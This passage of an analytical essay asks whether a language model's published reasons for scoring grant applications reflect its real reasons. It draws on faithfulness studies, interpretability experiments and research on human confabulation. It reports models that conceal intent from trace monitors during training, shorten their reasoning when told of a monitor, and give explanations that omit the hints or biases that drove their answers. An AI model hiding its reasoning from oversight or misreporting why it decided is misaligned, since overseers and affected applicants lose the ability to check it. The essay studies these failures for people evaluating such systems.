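These results are compatible with the hidden influences reported in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A factor that changes 4 loan decisions in 100 has little effect on how well an observer predicts decisions overall. An explanation can therefore do well on this test by describing the main criteria, even if it omits the applicant's religion.

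For the fund, a rationale may therefore be reasonable guidance for the next applicant but poor evidence that the model did nothing improper. Its value as guidance is also limited, because the best explanations corrected only about a third of the observers' mistakes.

### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of influential hints in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*. Young suggests that the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the studies judged acknowledgment differently.

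In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases to see how much the judging matters. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. A panel of three language models then reviewed the cases the search had missed, raising the total to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case on its own, found acknowledgment in 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods.

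| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the disagreement concerns what counts as acknowledgment. Suppose a trace notes that a professor favours C, works through the problem as if from scratch, and arrives at C. The phrase search counts this as acknowledgment because the trace mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace presents the professor's view as a reason for the answer, which this trace does not.

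The method also changes which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the phrase search and panel, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgements.

Young doesn't claim that any of the methods is correct, and no human labelled the cases to establish which one is. For a published rationale, though, the stricter standard is more useful. If a councillor's letter raised an applicant's score, members need to know that it did, and they couldn't learn that from a passing mention of the letter.

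Herrewijnen and colleagues raise two further problems. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, and small changes in wording or punctuation can alter its decision. If the fund adds a lease to the tool library's application and the score rises from 4 to 5, the lease may have caused the rise, or the model might have given the original application a 5 on a second run. The fund would have to run both versions several times to tell which.

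Repetition can also show that the model had no reason for giving one score rather than another. Suppose it scores the unchanged application ten times and gives it a 4 six times and a 5 four times. With a 5, the library would have received its grant. The lack of premises may explain why the scores are low, but not why this run produced a 4 instead of a 5. A published rationale is unlikely to include the fact that the refusal was partly due to chance.

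Averages over many cases are steadier. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their whole procedure five times on one model's loan decisions. They found an effect of gender all five times and an effect of English proficiency four times, and no effect changed direction between runs.

Asking for reasons may also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which requesting an explanation affected how accurately models answered. The reasons can influence a score only if the model writes them first, but then the fund may get different scores than it would have without asking. A fund that tests its model without explanations and later switches them on should test it again.

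### What an unfaithful trace can still reveal

An incomplete trace can still be useful. *Lie to Me* reports that Baker and colleagues distinguish a trace that exactly matches the model's computation from one that tends to reflect the behaviour a supervisor is looking for. A supervisor can work with the second kind. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also argued that unfaithful traces can be informative.

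A trace is better at raising suspicion than at removing it. If the tool library's trace includes a remark about the neighbourhood, the fund has good reason to run a paired test. But the fund learns very little from a trace that never mentions the neighbourhood, just as the lack of any mention of religion in the loan decisions didn't show that religion played no part.

How much readers can infer from a model's failure to mention a factor also depends on the factor. *Lie to Me* reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

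Even this limited value disappears if someone trains the model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its traces. Šekrst describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a second model read the traces during training. When the training pressure was too strong, the trained model learned to keep misbehaving and hide its intent. Merely instructing a model never to mention neighbourhoods is much milder, but a fund that does so similarly risks getting rationales that omit neighbourhoods and scores that still depend on the address.

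### What developers report

Most of the models in these studies are no longer the newest, and developers' own reports suggest that traces have become less dependable in some recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour, especially harmful behaviour, by reading its trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

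Part of the explanation may be that Astra needs its trace less. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the range of tasks the model can complete without any trace "is greatly expanded". A trace that the model doesn't need is less likely to show how it reached its answer.

Gizmodo also quotes the system card's finding that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately. A community that plans to publish a model's reasons would want to know whether telling the model about publication has a similar effect, but nobody appears to have tested this.

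In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and that its concerns come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. A grant fund has no reason to tell a model to do this, so the problem may be smaller for everyday rationales than those tests suggest.

Other developers have reported mixed results, according to Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in its more powerful models.

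Davies and Bearman also audited what these three companies disclose, up to mid-October 2026. None publishes faithfulness tests that cover all three ways a trace can mislead. OpenAI and Anthropic report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety reports don't cover it systematically. Much of the evidence comes from private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. A fund choosing a model for the honesty of its rationales therefore has no common score to compare.

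The fund also cannot assume that a result for one model applies to the next version. In *Lie to Me*, two DeepSeek models differed by 15 percentage points in how often they acknowledged hints, and two Qwen models by 12. The newer model acknowledged hints more often in both pairs, but Astra shows that an upgrade can also make things worse. If the fund's supplier replaced the model halfway through a grant round, the fund would need to repeat its paired tests before relying on the new model's rationales.

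## Can examining a model's internals reveal its actual reasons?

Young searched models' traces and answers for signs of the hints they had followed. In about one case in eight, neither contained any, so reading more of the model's text would not have helped. But anyone with access to a model's parameters can record the calculation that produces its text, change part of it and see what happens to the output.

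Researchers call the study of a model's internals interpretability. They have used it to show that some stated reasons are wrong and a few are right, mostly on inputs far shorter than a grant application.

### Reading a factor and testing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. The model's parameters are the same for every applicant but the activations differ, so any information the model has extracted from the tool library's application must be in the activations.

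A single number in these lists usually plays a part in many unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers. They call a pattern a feature if it appears when the text involves one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a missing lease. They also trace how one feature strengthens or weakens another on the way to the output.

A researcher might train a probe, a small program that uses the model's activations to predict whether an applicant has premises. If the probe is nearly always correct, the activations contain information about the missing premises, but that information may not have affected the score. To find out whether it did, the researcher has to change only the pattern that represents premises and see whether the score of 4 changes.

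Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Features for Texas became active before it answered, although the sentence never mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced these features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This change indicates that the Texas features helped produce the original answer.

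### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same study contains the clearest known mismatch between a model's method and its account of that method. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which, to map how the model adds two numbers. To draw such a graph, they first build a stand-in that imitates the model using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model until they test it by intervening in that model.

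For 36 + 59, the graph contained two routes that ran in parallel:

- A rough route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- An exact route used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced the calculation for this version of the question and found the same two routes.

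Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, usually by carrying the 1. Nobody shows it how to add within its own layers, so training produces whatever method works.

The researchers tested the last-digit feature in an unexpected place, a list of academic citations. The feature was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because that year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic, though it tests only one part of the account of 36 + 59.

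The schoolbook explanation is a sound justification, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it is unfaithful because the model used a different method. The difference hardly matters for addition, where both methods give the right answer, but it would matter for grant scores, where the two methods could favour different applicants.

The model's explanation was more accurate in a medical example. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision, explaining that she might have preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active, although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis, so the reason it first gave was at least part of the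 cause.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, though the researchers found no sign that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, the model worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. The second finding is more convincing because the researchers could see the backward reasoning, whereas the missing calculation might have taken place in a part of the model that their method misses.

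### Hiring decisions with and without race

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in names and pronouns, which signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

With little other context, the models treated the two candidates in each pair almost alike. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. A fund that tests its model on a simplified prompt could therefore miss a bias that appears with the real one.

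Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasoning for keywords and had another model review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's identity, and again found none. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker. Both explanations cited about twenty years of experience as a strength, and a military background and a badly formatted résumé as concerns, but the skills outweighed the concerns only in the explanation for Williams.

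The researchers tried to remove the bias from inside four open-weight models. They fed each model short, artificial texts that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which after some rescaling they call *u*, along which the activations vary with race or with gender. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the groups:

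v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the activation lies along the direction. After the change, every candidate's activation lies equally far along that direction, so the model can no longer use it to tell the groups apart.

In Mistral Small 24B, the realistic details had produced a gap of 11 points between Black and white candidates. Across all four models, the edit typically reduced gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Colleges differ in prestige and location as well as racial makeup, but the researchers had derived the direction from texts unrelated to colleges, which makes it more likely that the models were responding to race.

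Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of commercial models but edited the internals of open-weight ones, so they did not show in a single system both that the reasoning omitted the candidate's identity and that an internal cause linked identity to the decision. The paired résumés already establish, without any look at internals, that identity affected the commercial models' decisions. The edit mainly contributes a way to reduce that influence.

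It also had side effects. Scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. One model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 67.0% of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but this one looks too large for that. Raising the acceptance rate of the less favoured half of the candidates by 12 points would raise the overall rate by only 6. If the fund edited out the influence of neighbourhoods, everyone's scores might shift, which would make its pass mark of 6.0 stricter or more lenient than before.

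### Answers that come before the reasoning

A reasoning trace reads as though the model reaches its answer at the end. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, by trying to predict their final answers to multiple-choice questions from unfinished traces. They used three methods:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
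- The researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model read the unfinished text and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

On questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

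Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means that accuracy from reading the text rose about as fast as accuracy from probing the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The gap between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

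One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% confidence to one answer before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. In 215 of the model's 522 responses to easy questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish.

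Some of the visible hesitation reflected real uncertainty, since reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as frequent per step in those confident responses as in the others. But the researchers found no consistent time relationship between changes of mind in the text and changes in the activations.

If a model settles on a score of 4 before it writes about the missing premises, what it writes about them did not produce the score. The missing premises themselves might still have produced it, because the model had already read the application. This kind of probe can show when the model reached an answer, but finding out why requires a different test. Nobody has established whether scoring a grant application resembles recalling a fact or solving a science problem.

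A failed probe is also only weak evidence that information is absent. Simpler probes, which used one token at a time, did barely better than chance on the same activations. The successful ones combined information from the whole trace.

### What a model can put into words

Some factors may affect a score without the model being able to report them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of the model producing it, then or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gave them a pattern for each word the model might be ready to say.

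In one test, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The internal pattern for "soccer" appeared just before the model wrote that word. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model named rugby.

They then split the model's internal representation of each concept into the part made up of these word patterns and the remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation. Yet when they swapped in the word-pattern part of a different concept, that concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The small part therefore largely controls what the model reports. The 6–7% figure describes how the model represents a concept, not how many factors affect a decision, so it does not mean that a model can report only 6–7% of its reasons.

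Another experiment is more directly relevant to rationales. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the patterns. The word did appear when they asked which part of speech came next. So the model had used the property both times, but the property's name became available to report only when the question asked for it.

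Clumsy writing could work the same way. A model might register the style of the tool library's application and lower the score without forming anything like the statement "this is badly written". Its rationale would then omit style without any concealment. Asking the model later whether style had mattered might bring the idea into the reportable part for the first time, so the answer would be poor evidence of what happened during scoring. This extrapolates from grammar to grant scoring, and nobody appears to have tested it.

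When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying a text, the concept's pattern appeared more often than when they did not mention it, though less often than when they told the models to think about it. Telling a model to ignore an applicant's neighbourhood might therefore make the pattern for the neighbourhood appear more often, which is a reason to remove the address from the application instead.

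The paper compares the reportable part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents responses from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the research does not show whether the model has subjective experiences. A fund can leave that question open, because the swaps changed the model's reports whatever the mechanism is called.

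In its basic form, the method covers only concepts that fit into a single token, which excludes "no secure premises." Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

### Training a model to report its weights

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which the researchers set the right answer themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each had to make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat to buy. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher weighted sum, which is the same arithmetic as the fund's.

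Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices without showing them how heavily the character weighed each attribute. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the models' own weights from those. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to report how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could not have used common sense to work out the answers, such as whether the study's Macbeth liked low ceilings.

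The researchers then trained the models to report their weights more accurately, using the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on choices for which they had instilled no weights. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 means they match perfectly in proportion.

| Weights the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
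|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which lacked the instilled weights, scored only 0.10 and −0.01 at reporting them, so the trained models were doing more than guessing. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best comparable result for people is about 0.80.

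The improvement on existing weights matters most for the fund, since nobody would have instilled the weights its model uses for feasibility. But common sense could help more in guessing these weights, because a model's existing preferences probably resemble ordinary human ones.

A correlation of 0.74 is also compatible with serious errors about individual factors. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

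Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to give factors certain weights when choosing may also have taught the models to state those weights. An accurate report would be useful in a published rationale whether or not it came from introspection.

The larger problem is that the prompts named the five attributes and the researchers discarded responses that added others. The experiment therefore could not show whether a model would disclose a sixth factor, such as an applicant's religion. A model might report the relative importance of premises, budget and experience fairly accurately and still not mention that the applicant's neighbourhood affected its decision.

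This approach has the practical advantage of not requiring access to a model's activations. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the models' choices alone. With enough scored applications, the fund could do something similar and compare the result with the weights its model reports. To train the model to report its weights more accurately, the fund would need a supplier that lets customers train their own versions.

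### Access, cost and trust

Most of the other methods require the model's parameters. If the fund uses a commercial model over the internet, it can only send and receive text, and only the supplier can see the activations. The fund could switch to an open-weight model, but it would need suitable hardware and someone who knows how to do the analysis. The results also would not explain the old model's past decisions.

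Even with full access, much of the calculation remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Their stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly and takes as given how the model moves information between tokens, which may matter when a remark on one page affects how the model processes another.

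In March 2025 Anthropic estimated that tracing a model's computation takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 60 applications would take 180 hours, and a two-page application is many times longer than those prompts. Probes take much less effort once someone has built them, since a computer can run them on every application. But a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for, and a probe for premises will not show that clumsy writing counted against an application.

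Researchers also make choices that a community cannot easily check. They name the features, group them by hand and leave out pathways that seem unimportant. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified diagrams are partly subjective. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

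Outside groups have begun to check these tools. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies Anthropic's graph method to a mechanism that is already known, and Hugging Face reproduced a small example of the word-pattern method on an open model. These replications give some reason to trust the methods, but they cannot confirm an examiner's report about a particular grant decision.

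If the fund's supplier said it had looked inside the model and found that premises caused the score of 4, the tool library could not verify that claim either. It could reasonably ask what the supplier had changed in the model, how much the score had moved, and whether an examiner chosen by the library could repeat the test.

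## Is a rationale worth publishing if it did not cause the decision?

Even if nobody can establish why the model gave the tool library a 4 for feasibility, the fund could still publish the sentence about premises. It could argue that a volunteer on its old committee who gave a 4 would also have offered a sensible reason, and that nobody would have asked for proof that it was the real one.

The fund would have a point, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. But that doesn't settle what members should demand from a model. A reason that played no part in a decision may still be useful to the people the decision affects.

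### How well people know their own reasons

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

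Another of their studies closely resembles the later experiments that planted hints in models' prompts. It had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then do tasks such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the word pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never cited them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

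People also cited factors that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them reported that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their judgements but pick whichever cause seems plausible. They therefore tend to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A volunteer who marks down an application because it has no budget will probably say so, but one who is put off by clumsy writing may well give another reason, such as the premises.

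These studies don't establish how often people are wrong about their reasons in general, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected errors. They admit this, and add that their own predictions about which factors would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the stockings study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it misidentify what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might report accurately that one pair seemed softer, without knowing that its position had made it seem so.

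The stocking study revealed the error only in the combined results, since any one shopper might have picked the right-hand pair by chance. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect it in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

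Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned in a later interview are included. Their explanations for faces they had not chosen were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

According to The Psychologist, follow-up interviews confirmed that participants were not simply too polite to object. Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with tastes and smells. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

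This effect, which Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness, shows that people can fluently explain a decision they never made. Detail and confidence are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, whoever gives it. The effect doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. A choice between two strangers' faces also matters little, and a committee that has argued over an application for an hour has much more to report.

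### Is it a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that people ask too much of machines. A judge justifies a sentence by naming the considerations and the weight each had, and nobody expects a description of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same kind of explanation from a machine, such as a list of influential factors or a change that would have altered the result, and they object to treating access to its inner workings as the ideal.

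People seem to demand less transparency from human deciders than from algorithms, as Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found in three experiments. Human institutions often give no reasons for their decisions. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, points out that American juries are typically not allowed to explain their verdicts, and that judges give no reasons for the overwhelming majority of trial-level rulings.

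One reply is that a single algorithm can affect far more people than a single official. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some officials also affect millions, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. This seems right, but it doesn't help the fund much, because more is at stake when a model scores every application than when a volunteer scores twenty. By their principle, the model should meet a higher standard.

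Shared errors are a more serious difference. Suppose *n* assessors score the same application, each with errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two assessors' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If σ is 1 point and five volunteers make independent errors, their average is typically off by 0.45 points. If the fund runs one model five times and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 0.92 points. A hundred runs would reduce this only to 0.90. These correlations are invented, and real volunteers' errors are correlated too, since most of the shoppers in the stocking study presumably shared a bias that none of them noticed. But a fund can recruit volunteers who are unlike each other, and a group that one committee rejects can apply to another fund. If both funds use the same model, the second may repeat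 the first one's mistake.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly. Part of the argument concerns the fear that an AI might destroy humanity, which has little bearing on small grants. Hill's concern that AI may discriminate in ways that are new and better hidden is more relevant.

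Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, discussed earlier, support this. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, so a reviewer who looked only for the prejudices familiar from human recruiters would have missed them. Hill is rather generous in calling human opacity relatively safe, given the history of discrimination in hiring and lending, but reviewers can at least learn from that history what to look for.

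People also face consequences for their decisions. A volunteer who publishes a false reason may have to explain herself to her neighbours, whereas a model faces no penalty and will generate another reason on request. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because people have motives that lead them astray, and machines don't need such incentives. This overlooks that penalties also give people a reason to look for unintended mistakes. If the model can't be held responsible, someone at the fund has to adopt the rationale as the fund's own and answer for it.

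The most practical difference is that a model is much easier to test than a person. If the fund shows a volunteer an application twice, with only the neighbourhood changed, she will remember the first version. A model can score both versions as often as the fund likes, with no memory of earlier runs. Members who ask for evidence of what caused a decision can therefore often get it from a model, though they could rarely get it from a person. The double-standard objection is a good argument against banning a model until someone has explained its every inner step, but it doesn't justify skipping a test the fund could easily run.

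### What a justification is good for

Political philosophers who write about public reason hold that a group that imposes a decision on people who disagree owes them reasons they can assess and contest. On this view, how the group reached the decision matters less than whether those reasons are sound.

When a housing cooperative chooses a roofing contractor, one member might vote for a firm because it is cheap, another because it offers a long guarantee, and a third because she likes the owner. If the firm really is the cheapest and the guarantee is sound, the cooperative has a good justification for its choice, despite the third member's motive. The published rationale may not match any single member's reason for voting.

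Courts have the same difficulty. Schauer explains that each British judge has traditionally delivered a separate opinion, which leaves lawyers to piece together the reasons a majority agreed on. American appeal courts normally publish one opinion for the majority, which is easier to use but requires the judges to agree on a text. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, notes that critics of strict honesty for judges cite collegiality and the need to avoid too many separate opinions.

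Even if the lack of premises had no effect on the tool library's score, the published sentence lets the library identify mistakes that a refusal without a reason would not have exposed. If the library has a lease, it can prove the sentence false. If it operates from a van and the fund's rules don't require premises for mobile projects, the sentence reveals a breach of the rules.

The sentence also commits the fund in later decisions, because a reason applies to more than the case it was given for. If having no premises counts against the tool library, it should count against the next group without premises too. If the fund pays that group, the library can ask what made the difference. The fund may have a good answer, such as the group's much higher score for need, but it now has to give one.

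Judges openly bind themselves in this way. In the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Sherwin observes that modern judges admit to making law for future cases when they explain their decisions, sometimes by stating reasons from which later outcomes will follow. Decisions without reasons don't have this effect. According to Schauer, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions in the term that began in October 2006 and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It usually rejects petitions in a single line, and lawyers may not cite these refusals as precedent.

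A reason's wording determines how much it commits the fund to. "No premises" gives later applicants something to compare with their own cases, but "insufficient evidence of feasibility" would fit almost any decision. A language model that writes each rationale from scratch has no access to what it wrote last month unless someone includes that in its input, so the fund is responsible for keeping the commitment.

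None of this entitles the fund to pass off a justification as a cause. Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, distinguishes a narrow duty of candour, to avoid statements one believes to be false or misleading, from a broader one that includes disclosing weak points in the reasoning and possible psychological influences on it. A fund can meet the narrow duty even if it can't meet the broader one. It could write, "The committee relies on the following ground for this refusal," which is true if the committee has reviewed the ground and adopted it. "The model gave a 4 because the group has no premises" is a causal claim, and the fund shouldn't publish it without evidence. (The more careful wording would not satisfy a law that requires the factors actually considered.)

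People may also accept a reason just because one is given. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people who asked to jump a photocopier queue succeeded more often when they added "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason. Regularly publishing polite rationales could have the same effect on a fund's members and make them less inclined to check anything.

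### When every refusal has a good reason

Suppose 200 applications of equal quality score near the fund's pass mark, 100 from the north of the city and 100 from the south. The model slightly favours the north, so the fund pays for 60 northern projects and 40 southern ones.

Each of the 60 refused southern groups receives a letter citing a real weakness that the rules accept as a ground for refusal, such as having no premises, a thin budget or no experience of running a project. Borderline applications nearly always have both real weaknesses and real strengths, so the model can give a respectable reason for either decision. Many of the 60 successful northern groups have the same weaknesses, but the fund didn't hold those against them.

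A member could check all 60 letters and find nothing wrong. If refusal rates had been equal, the fund would have refused 50 southern groups, so about ten of the refusals are due to the neighbourhood, but nobody can say which ten. As with the stockings, the bias is visible only in the totals, so an appeal process that examines one case at a time will probably miss it.

The fund's commitments help a little, but only if it publishes reasons for its approvals as well as its refusals. Southern groups can then find northern groups that had no premises but were still approved, and ask why.

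### The census question

Members have a better chance of exposing a false reason when somebody chose it deliberately. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), states, cities and other groups challenged Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross had told Congress under oath that he did so "solely" because the Justice Department had asked for the data in December 2017, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. He claimed the department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

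This was a good justification on paper, since the Justice Department did make the request and enforcing the Voting Rights Act is a proper aim. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that the Court found no violation of the Constitution's census clause or the Census Act, and held that the evidence supported the secretary's decision.

The stated reason still failed. By five votes to four, as SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) records, the Court agreed that the matter should go back to the department, because the evidence did not match the secretary's explanation. That evidence came from outside the explanation:

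- Ross had been determined to add the question since he took office, and had told his staff to make it happen.
- His department "went to great lengths" to obtain the request from the Justice Department or any other willing agency, in a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added*.
- Lower courts noted that he had consulted hard-line opponents of immigration in the White House, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019).

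Someone who saw only the Justice Department's request and the secretary's explanation would have had little reason to doubt either. The order of events showed that the request had not prompted his decision, because he had wanted the question before anyone asked for it.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", meaning review by the courts. But he didn't demand a full account of the secretary's motives. He recognized that an agency typically has unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but objected that the Voting Rights Act had played "an insignificant role" in this decision. This middle standard is sensible for the fund too. The lack of premises need not be the whole cause of the 4, but it should have made a real contribution.

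A fund could contrive reasons in much the same way. A manager who dislikes the tool library might rerun the model until it produces a 4 with a respectable explanation, then publish that one. If the fund keeps every run, the discarded ones would show what he did. The records would reveal much less if, without anyone planning it, a model marked the library down for its prose but cited premises as the reason. The fund would then need a paired test, because there would be no earlier instruction to find.

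### One refusal or the next thousand

For a group contesting a single refusal, the justification usually matters most. If the tool library proves that it has a lease, a reviewer can overturn the decision because the stated reason does not hold, without finding out what happened inside the model.

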